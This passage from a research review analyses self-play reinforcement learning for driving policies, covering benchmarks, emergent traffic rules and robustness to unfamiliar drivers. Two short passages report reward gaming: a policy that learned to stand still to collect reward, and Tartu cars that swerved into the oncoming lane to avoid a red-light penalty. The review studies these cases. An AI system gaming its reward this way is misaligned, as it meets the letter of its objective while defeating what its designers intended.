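The experiment on the number of scenes comes closest to isolating its cause. The comparisons between one learner and many are harder to interpret.

### One learner or many

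Cornelisse and colleagues trained a policy that controlled one car per scene while all other road users repeated their recorded movements. They then tested it among replayed road users and among copies of itself. A collision counted as the policy's fault if the other vehicle was in front and the policy's car was moving toward it.

| Training | At-fault collisions among replays | Collisions among copies |
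|---|---|---|
| One learner among replays | 0.2–0.3% | 0.8–1.2% (at-fault only) |
| Pure self-play | 2.1% | 1.0% (all collisions) |
| Self-play regularised with 30 minutes of human driving | 0.7% | 0.2% (all collisions) |

The single learner's rate rose roughly fourfold when it drove among copies of itself. Cornelisse and colleagues say this is consistent with the idea that reactive, changing partners make a policy more robust.

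The comparison with pure self-play supports that idea only weakly. Pure self-play and the single learner did about equally well among copies. Pure self-play probably had a small advantage, because its 1.0% includes collisions that were not its fault. But among replayed humans, it caused seven to ten times as many collisions as the single learner. The only policy with a clear lead among copies had also been trained toward a model of human driving, so its lead can't be attributed to reactive partners alone.

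Each policy did best in the kind of traffic it had trained with. The replay-trained policy learned where human drivers usually go, and that other cars never make way, so it had to avoid every collision itself. When copies of it drive all the cars, they no longer follow the recorded paths and turn up in unfamiliar places. The pure self-play policy did worse in replayed traffic because it had practised with partners that could swerve or brake to avoid it, which replayed cars can't do.

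People in real traffic follow human conventions, as in the replays, but they also react, as the copies do. A policy's rank in either test therefore may not match its rank on the road.

*DriveZero* describes a larger comparison on nuPlan between two versions of DriveRL. In the self-play version, the policy controlled the tested car and up to ten others, while the remaining traffic followed recordings or the IDM formula. Xiaomi's team tested both versions on three sets of scenes, each with replayed and with reactive traffic.

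| Test set | Traffic | One learner | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Val14 | Replayed | 95.16 | 95.09 |
| Val14 | Reactive | 94.25 | 93.92 |
| Test14-hard | Replayed | 89.97 | 90.04 |
| Test14-hard | Reactive | 89.18 | 88.96 |
| Test14-random | Replayed | 94.50 | 95.04 |
| Test14-random | Reactive | 95.00 | 95.63 |
| Mean | | 93.01 | 93.11 |

Self-play scored higher in three settings and lower in three. Its largest leads came on Test14-random, which has only 261 scenarios, so a gain of 0.6 points could come from one or two fewer complete failures. For both versions, the team reported the checkpoint (a saved state of the network) that scored highest.

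The two versions also received different amounts of training. Self-play ran a quarter as many scenes in parallel but made twice as many updates, so it simulated about half as much traffic. But the policy controlled up to eleven cars in each scene, so self-play may still have produced several times as many transitions. The near tie therefore doesn't show how the two versions would compare with equal amounts of training.

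Xiaomi's team blames the benchmark's IDM cars for the near tie. This is plausible, and tests with replayed cars don't reward natural interaction either. So nuPlan could miss a real benefit of self-play, but that doesn't show the benefit exists. So far, the team's evidence from real roads is a video of the self-play version on a crowded urban road, with no comparison to the single learner.

Jaeger and colleagues achieved another strong result without self-play. They trained their policy, CaRL, on 500 million samples in nuPlan, one two-thousandth of GIGAFLOW's experience. Their paper reports a score of 90.6 on Val14 with reactive traffic, while *DriveZero* lists 93.12, which is close to GIGAFLOW's 93.80. CaRL had the advantage of training in the benchmark's own simulator, whereas GIGAFLOW's policy did not.

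None of these experiments separates the effect of partners reacting from the effect of their learning. Researchers could test this by training a new driver in traffic controlled by a finished self-play policy that is no longer updated. If the new driver were as robust as one trained in ordinary self-play, reactive traffic would be enough. If it were less robust, the gradual improvement of its partners would matter too.

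### More practice

Self-play produces more experience from the same scene than training a single car does. A typical Waymo scene has about 11 moving cars, so each simulated step yields about 11 transitions instead of one. The simulator has to move those cars anyway, although running the network for each adds some computation.

More experience can greatly improve driving. When Jaeger and colleagues increased CaRL's training on CARLA from 10 million to 300 million samples, its driving score rose from 31 to 64. But they also made the batches 16 times larger, which may account for some of the gain.

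Whether larger batches improve driving depends on the reward. A widely used driving reward adds up separate terms for speed, position and heading. When Jaeger and colleagues quadrupled the batch size with this reward, the score fell from 34 to 2. On many routes, the policy had learned to stand still, which earned the position and heading rewards without any risk. With their simpler reward for completing the route, the same change raised the score from 21 to 38.

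Another billion transitions of ordinary self-play changed the *CounterPlay* policy's score on a set of interactive scenes by less than half a point. When the policy spent the same amount of training retrying its failures, it scored 7.9 points higher on average across eight kinds of traffic. The gain was largest among replayed cars, at 10.0 points, and smallest among cautious versions of the policy itself, at 5.7.

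At that stage, the choice of situations to practise clearly mattered more than an extra 1% of experience. Ten times as much ordinary self-play could still help, since GIGAFLOW's policy became reliable at its hardest merging test only after the first tenth of its training.

### Random disturbances

Xiaomi's team also trained self-play versions of DriveRL with three disturbances: gaps in the record of past movements, noise in the vehicles' motion, and cars ahead that suddenly brake. These lowered the mean nuPlan score from 93.11 to 92.29. The drop was largest on Test14-hard, where the score with reactive traffic fell from 88.96 to 87.47.

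This controlled comparison mainly shows how the disturbances affect driving in undisturbed traffic. A policy that keeps extra distance in case the car ahead brakes may lose progress and gain nothing if that car never brakes. The team still used extensive randomisation for its real vehicles, where perception errors are unavoidable. GIGAFLOW's ablations support the opposite conclusion from the nuPlan scores, since its researchers credit varied rewards with making the policy more robust.

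Low collision rates in recorded scenes are possible without randomisation. Cornelisse and colleagues used none, and their regularised policy caused collisions in 0.7% of tests with replayed humans. But they consider randomisation a promising way to make their drivers more cautious, and suggest adding noise and blind drivers like GIGAFLOW's.

### More scenes

The number of training scenes has the clearest effect. Cornelisse and colleagues trained pure self-play policies on between 10 and 50,000 Waymo scenes with the same reward. In unseen scenes with replayed humans, at-fault collisions fell from about 14% to between 0.5% and 1%, and collisions of any kind fell from 25.2% to 2%.

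The final at-fault rate is lower than the 2.1% reported for pure self-play in the paper's main results, and the paper does not explain the difference. The rate fell almost sevenfold even if the final figure is 2.1%.

The researchers repeated the test on 200 difficult scenes, which they selected by counting how often the test car's recorded path crossed the paths of others. They ran each scene ten times.

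| Training scenes | At-fault collisions among replays | All collisions among replays | At-fault collisions among IDM cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.2% | 50.1% | 42.8% |
| 100 | 29.9% | 34.3% | 28.9% |
| 1,000 | 7.6% | 12.2% | 5.8% |
| 10,000 | 4.1% | 10.2% | 3.2% |
| 50,000 | 4.9% | 8.7% | 3.8% |

The policy trained on 10 scenes also practised with partners that reacted and improved, yet it caused a collision in almost half of these tests. Learning together is therefore not enough to make a driver robust. Without varied scenes, the cars can learn behaviour that works only from a few starting positions.

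Most of the benefit comes from the first 10,000 training scenes. Between 10,000 and 50,000 scenes, total collisions among replayed traffic fell slightly, while at-fault collisions rose slightly. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* also found no meaningful performance gap between training and unseen scenes once the policy had trained on at least 10,000.

Each recorded scene brings its own starting positions and goals as well as a map, so adding scenes varies more than the streets. GIGAFLOW used only eight original maps but created new traffic on them in every episode. Its results suggest that a policy needs many different situations, some of which can take place on the same streets.

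Adding more recordings of the same kind may also do little for the hardest situations. Cornelisse and colleagues note that their scenes are short and that the cars in them seldom interact closely. They propose training the policy more often on scenes where its actions have large advantages, a sign that it has not yet mastered them. The recorded scenes are also a weak test of learning together, because reactive partners can contribute little when cars rarely get in each other's way.

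## Which traffic rules emerge and which do not

Human drivers use traffic rules to settle who goes first when cars get in each other's way. A self-play driver can follow a rule for different reasons. Engineers may have written the rule into the reward, as with GIGAFLOW's penalty for crossing a stop line on red. Other rules, such as keeping a distance from other cars, benefit even a selfish driver because they reduce its crashes. Conventions, such as driving on the right, help only when other drivers follow them too, and self-play may settle on ones that people do not use.

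### Early experiments

*Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments* (Pal, Philion and colleagues, 2020) was an early test of whether traffic rules emerge. Each car earned +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road, with small penalties for jerky driving and for being far from the destination. Each car had a simulated laser scanner with a range of 50 metres, and the researchers could degrade it by blanking out a random share of its rays.

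The cars received the state of a traffic light as one of three numbers, but the reward did not depend on that number. A car alone at a junction had no reason to obey the light. In traffic, the cars learned to stop at one number and go at another, and they obeyed more consistently when the junction was crowded or their scanners were poor. Training did not specify which number meant stop, so the researchers had to watch each trained policy to work out which number to call red.

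With eight cars, traffic formed two lanes on the right-hand side of the road, while a smaller number of cars circled the junction as if it were a roundabout. The car that reached a junction first also left it first about 85% of the time. The cars kept a safe stopping distance 98.45% of the time, compared with 99.56% for recorded human drivers.

On a one-way highway, faster cars settled on the right and slower ones on the left. Separating them helps because a slow car holds up a fast one behind it. But the choice of side is arbitrary, and this arrangement is the opposite of the usual rule in countries that drive on the right.

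In these simple experiments, cars could not change lanes after choosing a path. The stated aim of training was to maximise the sum of all the cars' returns, so these drivers may have been less selfish than GIGAFLOW's.

### GIGAFLOW's approach rebuilt for Tartu

In August 2026, Sisask and colleagues at the University of Tartu in Estonia studied the question again with far more training. They hope to put a self-play policy in a real car in Tartu, so they rebuilt GIGAFLOW's approach in PufferDrive on a detailed map of the city. Each training episode placed 32 vehicles in a 200 × 200 metre area, along with up to 48 stationary vehicles and pedestrians who followed fixed paths.

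They trained two networks for 8 to 10 days each on a single graphics processor. One is based on the Deep Sets architecture and resembles GIGAFLOW's network but adds a memory. It trained on 630 years of driving. The other, a Transformer, runs more slowly and trained on 57 years. Each has about 600,000 parameters, a tenth of GIGAFLOW's total.

| Test | Deep Sets | Transformer | GIGAFLOW |
|---|---|---|---|
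| CARLA testing routes, driving score | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| CARLA LAV routes, driving score | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| CARLA Longest6 routes, driving score | 18 | 23 | 92 |
| Waymax, collision rate | 4.32% | 2.20% | 0.43% |
| Waymax, GIGAFLOW's combined score | 93.61% | 96.35% | 99.16% |

On the CARLA testing routes, the Transformer's rate of red-light violations was 2.20, against 0.01 for GIGAFLOW, and its rate of stop-sign violations was 0.73, against zero. Its rate of collisions with other vehicles was 0.02, lower than GIGAFLOW's 0.07, so these collisions explain little of its low CARLA scores. The Tartu policies also often failed to finish. They left the route in 45% of scenarios, often when stopped cars blocked the way to the next waypoint, and got stuck in 17%.

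On Waymax, basic car handling was a bigger problem. Sisask and colleagues inspected 56 failures and found that 45% came from leaving too little room at the side, either next to the road edge or when passing another vehicle.

The two projects differ in many ways that could contribute to the gap.

| | GIGAFLOW | Tartu |
|---|---|---|
| Training maps | Variants of CARLA's own maps | Tartu, 436 km of lanes |
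| Experience | 9,500 years | 57 or 630 years |
| Length of an episode | Up to 6 minutes | 20 to 40 seconds |
| Route information | Distances to the goal along nearby lanes | Positions of the next two waypoints |
| Collision penalty at speed v | w + 0.1·v, with w up to 3 | w·(1 + 0.1·v), with w up to 1 |
| Stop-sign penalty | Unclear | None |
| Blind or suddenly braking drivers | Yes | None described |

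The difference in experience is smaller when counted in transitions, because Tartu's time steps are a third as long. GIGAFLOW trained on a trillion transitions, about five times as many as the Deep Sets policy and 56 times as many as the Transformer. The Deep Sets policy had eleven times as much experience as the Transformer but was not better overall, and it collided more on both benchmarks. Because the networks also differ, we can infer little from this about how more training would affect either one.

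Network size seems a less likely cause, since larger networks made little difference in preliminary experiments, although Sisask and colleagues still list size among the things to increase. The unfamiliar maps probably mattered more, at least in CARLA, where the policies sometimes stopped halfway through tight turns they had room to complete.

During training, the researchers randomly varied how strongly each car responded to steering and acceleration, without including this in the car's observations. Policies trained without this variation steered too much or too little in CARLA and made no meaningful progress.

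### Red lights and stop signs

Writing a rule into the reward doesn't guarantee that a policy will follow it as intended. Sisask and colleagues watched 110 of the Transformer's red-light violations and estimate that 84% came from a mismatch between their simulator's definition of a violation and CARLA's. Their simulator penalises a car whose bounding box touches the stop line while the light is red. CARLA also penalises a car that has already crossed the line but is not fully inside the junction when the light turns red.

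The other 16% were reward hacking, or earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. In the Tartu simulator, a stop line covers only the lane entering the junction, so a car facing a red light can avoid the penalty by swinging into the oncoming lane and entering the junction from there.

A detour against the lane direction can lose less reward than crossing the line on red. At the highest penalty weights, which the researchers used for testing, crossing on red loses 1. Driving against the lane direction loses about 0.25 per second, so a one-second detour loses about a quarter as much. Waiting avoids both penalties but delays every later reward.

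It is unclear why GIGAFLOW's policy did not learn the same trick. Sisask and colleagues believe that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues modelled red lights in much the same way. The largest penalty for driving against traffic was also similar.

Sisask and colleagues suggest an extra penalty for driving through a junction on red, whichever lane the car used to enter it. Wu and colleagues check whether the area swept by a moving car crosses the stop line on red, so a car that waits at the line is not penalized. But this check still depends on how far across the road the line extends.

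Stop signs show what happens when the reward omits a rule. The Tartu map does not distinguish stop signs from yield signs. Because yield signs are much more common in the city, the researchers treated every such line as a yield line and gave no penalty for crossing one. They then watched 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA:

- In 62%, the car had no other vehicle to give way to.
- In 24%, it did stop for another vehicle, but before or after the sign.
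- In 14%, it did not stop and created a dangerous situation.

Most of the time, the policy learned the part of the rule that prevents crashes but not the part that requires stopping at an empty junction. Wu and colleagues write the full rule into their simulator, where a car must stay below a set speed for a certain time before it may cross the line.

Wu and colleagues' reward, like GIGAFLOW's, penalises driving against the lane direction, so their cars do not have to develop a shared convention about which side of the road to use. They trained one policy only on maps of US cities. In Singapore, where people drive on the left, its traffic was as realistic as that of a policy whose training included Singapore (realism scores of 0.747 and 0.748). It had learned to follow the lane direction on the map instead of keeping to one side.

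### Who gives way

Sisask and colleagues also built test scenes on the Tartu map and judged the Transformer's driving by eye. In 128 of these scenes, a car started in the wrong lane for its turn, and it turned from the wrong lane only once. For right turns it usually changed lanes almost immediately, but for left turns it waited until one to three seconds before the turn.

The cars may have learned this rule indirectly from their waypoints. In training, the waypoints follow legal connections between lanes, and a car has to come within 1 to 3 metres of each one, so the reward already favours the correct lanes.

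The policy showed no sign of following right of way. In 63 scenes, one car approached on a main road and another on a side road with a stop line, timed so that they would collide if neither changed speed. No cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of scenes and the car on the side road in only 41%. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed the outcome in only one scene.

These drivers evidently had some way of deciding who went first, but the stop line had almost no effect on it. Their choices were compatible because both cars ran the same policy. A person on the main road would expect to go first every time, but this policy might pull out from the side road in more than half of such encounters. The tests did not include a driver who insisted on going first from the main road, so they don't show whether the policy would notice in time and brake.

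Pal and colleagues' cars learned to use traffic lights without any reward for doing so, while the Tartu drivers ignored stop lines. The Tartu drivers' better perception could explain the difference. They receive the exact positions of up to 63 nearby objects and can settle a conflict by watching each other, whereas Pal and colleagues' cars relied on the lights more when their scanners were poor. Sisask and colleagues plan to add hidden objects and detection errors before real-world use. If poor perception makes road markings useful, their drivers should then start paying attention to the stop lines.

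The policy also behaved only partly like a human driver at crosswalks. In 64 scenes with a pedestrian waiting at the kerb, it stopped in 39%. When the researchers made the pedestrian walk across, it stopped before the crosswalk in 14% of scenes, drove behind the pedestrian in 71% and drove in front of the pedestrian in 15%.

Sisask and colleagues report a yielding rate of 85%, counting both stopping and passing behind a pedestrian as yielding. Many pedestrians would probably not feel that a car steering behind them had given way. But the result makes sense under the reward, because passing behind someone avoids a collision and loses less time than stopping. Pedestrians in training kept to fixed paths whatever the cars did, so a driver gained nothing by inviting one to cross.

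A penalty for passing a waiting pedestrian would be fairly easy to add. A penalty for violating right of way is harder to add, because Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way for a program to decide whether a car yielded at a line. They suggest learning such rules from human driving, as Cornelisse and colleagues do.

### What one careful driver can do

The Tartu study also tested whether reward conditioning produced drivers with different styles. During the last tenth of the Transformer's training, cars drove close to whichever position in the lane their reward favoured. Cars with a very low penalty for leaving the road did so more often, but raising the penalty weight above 0.25 made no further difference.

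Collisions depended on both drivers. In 49% of collisions, at least one driver had a collision weight below 0.1, and in 8% both did. The simulator draws the weights uniformly between 0 and 1, so one can estimate how common each pairing was and compare the risks.

| Drivers with a weight below 0.1 | Share of pairs | Share of collisions | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 81% | 51% | 1 |
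| One | 18% | 41% | 3.6 |
| Both | 1% | 8% | 12.7 |

Sisask and colleagues suggest that avoiding a collision depends on both drivers, which limits what either can do alone. A simple model supports this. Suppose a crash happens only when both drivers fail to prevent it, and a reckless driver fails 3.6 times as often as any other. Two reckless drivers would then crash 3.6², or about 13, times as often as two other drivers, which is very close to the observed figure.

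By this estimate, a more careful driver who meets a reckless one is about 3.5 times less likely to crash than a second reckless driver would be, but still much more likely to crash than in ordinary traffic. The true difference may be smaller, because cars with a collision weight below 0.5 keep driving after a crash in this simulator, so the same reckless car can be counted several times.

These drivers were also more reckless than GIGAFLOW's. In the Tartu reward, the weight multiplies the whole collision penalty, including the part that grows with speed. A driver with a weight of 0.05 loses 0.1 for a crash at 10 m/s, less than the 0.25 it earns for reaching a waypoint. In GIGAFLOW, a driver with the same weight would lose 1.05 for a crash at that speed.

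Even after practice among reckless drivers, the Tartu policies still relied on other vehicles to cooperate. Sisask and colleagues list this overreliance among the likely reasons for the policies' low benchmark scores. In CARLA, for example, their policy sometimes pulled out to overtake while another car was approaching. Both cars braked in time, but then neither made room and they remained stuck. GIGAFLOW's blind and suddenly braking drivers were meant to discourage such reliance.

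### Pedestrians and cyclists that learn

Pedestrians with fixed paths cannot learn to wait, hurry or negotiate with a driver. *SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists together in Wu and colleagues' simulator, without recorded human behaviour. All three use the same network to process the scene, but each type has its own memory, actions and rewards.

| | Vehicles | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
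|---|---|---|---|
| Top speed | About 20 m/s | 3 m/s | About 10 m/s |
| Possible actions | 12 | 50, including an immediate stop | 49 |
| Collision weight | 2 to 4, doubled for hitting a pedestrian | 0.5 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Reward for position | Staying centred and aligned with the lane | Penalty for being on the road outside a crosswalk | Bonus for riding near the edge of the road |

The rewards therefore directly encourage much of what these road users learn. A pedestrian on the road outside a crosswalk loses between 0.5 and 2 units of reward per second, while reaching a goal earns 1. Five seconds of jaywalking cancel the reward from at least two and a half goals, so a preference for crosswalks would be unsurprising.

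The reward has no term for walking in groups, yet Chang and colleagues found that as the number of pedestrians rose from 64 to 1,024, they clustered more and moved more in the same direction. This may not reflect a social rule, since many people walking along the same pavements will often be close together and heading the same way, and the study compared them only with pedestrians frozen in place at random angles.

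Chang and colleagues also measured how closely the simulated traffic resembled real traffic. Their road users scored 0.631, against 0.619 for GIGAFLOW, whose pedestrians followed a script in this test. The score fell to 0.604 when all types of road user shared the same dynamics and rewards, and the vehicles' score fell the most. But that change also made cars move like pedestrians, so the drop is weak evidence on whether cars benefit from more realistic neighbours.

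The planning results are more relevant to whether learning together makes a driver robust. On the 80 difficult scenes of interPlan, the jointly trained vehicle policy scored 67.50, compared with 54.19 for one trained with scripted pedestrians and no cyclists. On the larger set of 335 scenes, the scores were closer, at 70.14 and 66.65. Both policies had the same maps, vehicle dynamics and vehicle rewards, so this is fairly good evidence that learning alongside other kinds of road user helps, although part of the gain may come from adding cyclists.

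A policy can also score highly without such training. Wu and colleagues' policy, which controls only vehicles, scored 70.87 and 71.31 on the same two sets after training among rule-based road users and obstacles. Chang and colleagues also acknowledge that traffic rules and right-of-way conventions may not emerge if the rewards omit them, even when every kind of road user is learning.

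## How self-play drivers cope with unfamiliar drivers

In the Tartu junction tests, the cars never collided even though they ignored the stop line. Both cars ran the same policy, so their choices were compatible. Researchers can test how a self-play driver copes with unfamiliar driving habits by keeping the scene the same and changing who drives the other cars.

### Eight kinds of traffic

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* tests how driving policies cope with unfamiliar drivers, using a benchmark called BehaviorBench. The tested policy drives one car in eight kinds of traffic, one kind at a time. Pedestrians and cyclists always repeat their recorded movements.

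The scenes come from Waymo's recordings. One set contains 1,000 random scenes. The other contains 1,000 interactive scenes, chosen for features such as recorded paths that cross the tested car's path and long periods when a possible collision is less than three seconds away. A run scores zero if the tested car causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal. Otherwise, it is scored out of 100, with 80% of the score based on how well the car followed its lane and 20% on how smoothly it drove.

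The self-play policy in the main tests trained for 100 billion transitions, which took about 20 hours on eight graphics processors. Its reward covered only reaching the goal, colliding and leaving the road, and it had no reward conditioning. These are its results on the interactive scenes:

| Traffic | How the other cars drive | At-fault collisions | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | They run the tested policy | 0.5% | 96.9% |
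| Aggressive | A separate, reward-conditioned self-play network with a collision weight of 0.2 | 0.9% | 96.2% |
| Mixed | The same separate network, with each car in one of three styles | 3.1% | 86.8% |
| Normal | The same separate network with a collision weight of 3 | 3.4% | 88.8% |
| IDM | They follow their lanes and adjust only their speed | 4.0% | 80.2% |
| SMART | A network trained to imitate human drivers moves all the cars together | 4.6% | 81.5% |
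| Cautious | The same separate network with a collision weight of 3, rewarded only for arriving at under 5 m/s | 5.9% | 76.0% |
| Log replay | They repeat recorded human paths | 21.2% | 63.7% |

The policy caused about eight times as many collisions among IDM cars as among copies of itself, and about 40 times as many among cars replayed from logs. Its score fell from 59.5 among copies to 38.8 among replayed cars. The random scenes were easier, but the pattern was similar, with at-fault collisions in 0.3% of tests among copies and 9.5% among replayed cars.

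Log replay is an unusually harsh test because replayed cars can't brake for anyone, but most of these collisions were still avoidable. PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner from 2023, caused a collision in only 3.1% of the same tests, largely by holding back, and it reached just 21% of its goals. The self-play policy pushed ahead much more often, which works among copies that make room but fails with replayed cars.

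The tested policy drove almost as well among aggressive cars as among copies of itself, but caused over six times as many collisions among cautious ones. The aggressive and cautious cars run the same network, which was trained separately from the tested policy. If the policy relied on conventions specific to its own training run, it should have driven badly among both. The problem therefore seems to be the other cars' driving style. A policy trained only among drivers in a hurry may act as if the car ahead will keep moving.

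The rule for assigning fault makes this contrast look a little larger than it is. The policy is at fault when it hits a car in front but normally not when it is hit from behind, so slow traffic creates more chances for it to be at fault. But any collision ends a run, and the policy reached 96.2% of its goals among aggressive cars, so it cannot have been in many crashes there, whoever was at fault.

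A planner that imitates people can also cause more collisions among unfamiliar drivers. When the researchers used SMART, one such planner, to drive the tested car, it caused collisions in 4.3% of tests among copies of itself, 14.3% among IDM cars and 15.3% among cautious cars.

The researchers tested versions of the self-play policy saved throughout training. The collision rate among cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) stayed about ten times the rate among copies of the policy, with no steady improvement as training continued. The gap was even larger for a second policy trained with a richer reward, which included terms for comfort and lane position.

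The self-play policy scored higher on the interactive scenes than IDM, PDM-Closed and SMART in all eight kinds of traffic, partly because the scoring gives zero for arriving late as well as for crashing. In log replay, the self-play policy scored 38.8 and SMART scored 37.7, even though the self-play policy caused more than twice as many collisions as SMART.

The researchers also combined the policy with PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner. The planner drives until all 15 of its candidate paths score zero, then the learned policy takes over. A short simulation checks eight of the policy's preferred actions before the car carries one out. The combination cut at-fault collisions from 4.0% to 0.5% among IDM cars, but only from 21.2% to 14.6% in log replay.

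### What reward conditioning changes

GIGAFLOW's drivers trained with varied rewards, while the policy above did not. *CounterPlay* fills part of this gap by starting from a reward-conditioned policy that trained for the same 100 billion transitions and testing it in the same eight kinds of traffic. This policy used the normal style during the main tests. The averages on the interactive scenes are:

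| | Simple, fixed reward | Reward conditioning, normal style |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions | 5.5% | 3.8% |
| Successful trips | 83.8% | 68.4% |
| Score | 50.2 | 58.5 |

The reward-conditioned policy caused about a third fewer collisions than the other policy but also finished fewer trips. It scored higher because the trips it finished were better, averaging about 86 points each, compared with 60 for the other policy. This is unsurprising because its training reward included comfort and lane position.

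Reward conditioning may still help with unfamiliar drivers. The difference in score between the two policies was largest in log replay, at almost 17 points, compared with about 7 among cars running the simple-reward policy. But the policies differ in both the content of their rewards and how much those rewards vary, so the difference in score can't be attributed to variety alone.

The simple-reward recipe also did much worse than GIGAFLOW on nuPlan's Val14 scenarios, where the other vehicles follow the IDM formula. A version trained on nuPlan's maps scored 91.5 for avoiding at-fault collisions, compared with 98.4 for GIGAFLOW. The gap has more than one possible explanation, because GIGAFLOW had ten times as much experience and trained among blind and suddenly braking drivers. Still, GIGAFLOW's score shows that self-play does not always transfer poorly to IDM traffic.

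### Drivers from separate training runs

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a more reassuring result. Its method, NOMAD, takes a policy that imitates drivers in one city and adapts it to another through self-play on the new city's map. During self-play, regularisation pulls the policy towards the original imitation policy. The policy trained on Boston recordings reached 42% of its goals in Singapore before this adaptation and 87% to 94% afterwards, depending on the saved version.

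To check whether drivers had learned conventions that work only with copies of themselves, Wang and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds. They tested all 25 pairings of the resulting drivers at 48 saved stages of training across three pairs of cities. When drivers from different seeds were paired, their success rate was never more than half a percentage point below the rate among copies. At the most successful stage for Singapore, both rates were 94.3%.

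In log replay, the adapted policy still did far better than the original imitation policy, but its success rate was lower than when it drove among copies of itself. Wang and colleagues suggest that merging and yielding manoeuvres failed because the replayed cars did not respond as the copies had.

The two projects therefore agree about replayed traffic. They seem to disagree mainly because NOMAD's cross-play test changes much less than BehaviorBench does. All five NOMAD runs start from the same imitation policy, and the same penalty pulls them back toward it. Wang and colleagues attribute the good match to this shared starting point. In the Diplomacy experiments, by contrast, self-play agents trained without human games did poorly together even though they differed only in their random seed.

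Cars in NOMAD's scenes also have little opportunity to interact, so incompatible driving conventions can go unnoticed. The typical Singapore test scene starts with three vehicles, with the nearest neighbour 27 metres away, and typically half the vehicles are stationary. BehaviorBench's interactive scenes, by contrast, are designed to contain many crossing paths.

The success rate is also not very sensitive to changes in safety. Only 0.7% of NOMAD's trips in Singapore failed with a collision. Even if cross-play had raised the collision rate by half, the success rate would have dropped by only about 0.35 percentage points, which is less than the usual variation between training runs.

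A more revealing experiment would repeat the cross-play test without the human anchor. Wang and colleagues also trained pure self-play drivers in Singapore, but reported cross-play results only for the regularised ones. NOMAD is therefore good evidence that regularised self-play can produce compatible drivers, but it provides little evidence about pure self-play.

### Retrying failures in another style

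*CounterPlay* tries to repair the reward-conditioned policy's failures, most of which are timeouts, by retrying them from an earlier moment in another driving style.

The system uses the critic to decide how far back to go. It looks at states saved between 0.5 and 6 seconds before the failure and sets a threshold:

threshold = V_max − 0.5 · (V_max − V_f)

Here V_max is the highest value in that period and V_f is the value at the moment of failure. If the value fell from 0.8 to 0.2, for example, the threshold is 0.5. The method then retries from the latest saved state whose value is at least the threshold, when the situation has started to deteriorate but is probably still recoverable.

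From there, the simulator replays the situation once in the driver's original style and once in each of five styles, ranging from cautious to aggressive. The other cars keep their own styles and can react. The system considers only retries that finish the trip safely without causing new or earlier accidents for others. It picks the one with the fewest accidents among other vehicles, breaking ties by earliest arrival. It then runs that retry again with new random draws and uses it for training only if it succeeds again.

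In the first round, all the versions share the same random draws. Otherwise, a retry might succeed because the driver happened to sample a lucky action rather than because of the change of style. About 41% of the searches found an acceptable retry, and 88% of those retries succeeded again.

Training then transfers the behaviour to the policy's normal style. During a retry, the network may have received aggressive reward weights. The system records the probability the network gave to every action and trains it to produce similar probabilities when it receives normal weights. This method, called distillation, scored 66.6, against 61.4 for ordinary PPO training on the same retries.

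The budget of 1 billion transitions includes all the failed retries. For comparison, the researchers gave another copy of the original policy the same amount of ordinary self-play. These are the scores on the interactive scenes:

| Traffic | Original policy | More self-play | *CounterPlay* | Gain over more self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 55.7 | 53.5 | 63.5 | 10.0 |
| IDM | 49.0 | 50.9 | 59.7 | 8.8 |
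| SMART | 59.0 | 56.8 | 65.5 | 8.7 |
| Simple-reward self-play policy | 66.8 | 65.3 | 73.5 | 8.3 |
| Normal | 60.6 | 61.9 | 70.2 | 8.3 |
| Aggressive | 68.5 | 69.5 | 76.4 | 7.0 |
| Mixed | 59.3 | 60.6 | 67.3 | 6.7 |
| Cautious | 49.4 | 51.0 | 56.7 | 5.7 |
| Mean | 58.5 | 58.7 | 66.6 | 7.9 |

The repaired policy improves on the original by about as much with unfamiliar drivers as with familiar ones. In the last four rows before the mean, the original policy's own network drives the other cars, and the average gain over the original policy is 8.2 points. In the four kinds of traffic from outside that network, it is 8.0. *CounterPlay* reports larger gains in the outside traffic and takes them as a sign that the repaired policy copes better with unfamiliar drivers, but that pattern depends on which policy it is compared with.

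The evidence is mixed on whether more self-play makes the policy more specialised to familiar traffic. It lowered the policy's score by about two points both in log replay and among SMART cars, but raised it by one or two points among cars driven by the policy's own network. On the random scenes, however, more self-play raised the log-replay score by more than three points.

Training against older versions of the policy, a common remedy for this kind of specialisation in games, did not help either. The mean score on the interactive scenes was 58.7, the same as with ordinary self-play. A billion transitions may be too few to show a benefit, and older versions of the same policy may still drive similarly.

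### Hesitation as the main failure

*CounterPlay* also found that, across the eight kinds of traffic, 23.1% of the original policy's interactive runs timed out and 3.8% ended in an at-fault collision. The repaired policy completed 45.9% of the runs that had timed out, compared with only 4.9% after more self-play. However, the repaired policy failed in about 5% of the runs that the original had completed.

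The retries show that the network could already perform most of the manoeuvres it needed, but its normal style rarely selected them. Retrying with only the aggressive style gave a final score of 65.8, nearly as high as with all five styles. Retrying in the driver's original style gave 59.8, and using only the cautious style gave 57.0, slightly below the policy's starting score.

An even simpler remedy would be to set the original policy to drive aggressively. That raises its score from 58.5 to 69.9, higher than *CounterPlay* achieves in the normal style, but it also raises the at-fault collision rate from 3.8% to 4.4%. After *CounterPlay*'s training, the aggressive style scored 73.6 with a collision rate of 1.9%, so the training does more than make the car drive more aggressively.

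*CounterPlay* compares less favourably on safety in the normal style, where it reduced at-fault collisions to 2.6%, while more ordinary self-play reduced them to 2.2%. However, the policy given more self-play still waited.

These results add a second kind of failure to the one in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*. The simple-reward policy drives into cars that don't make room, while the reward-conditioned policy often gives way for too long. A driver can therefore have a low collision rate in unfamiliar traffic and still seldom get through. BehaviorBench counts both failures, but its runs last only nine seconds, so a driver that times out might have gone a few seconds later or never.

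### Mixing other drivers into training

A more direct way to prepare a policy for unfamiliar drivers is to train it alongside road users it doesn't control. Wu and colleagues do this in TerraZero, where many of the road users follow programmed rules and the learning policy drives the rest.

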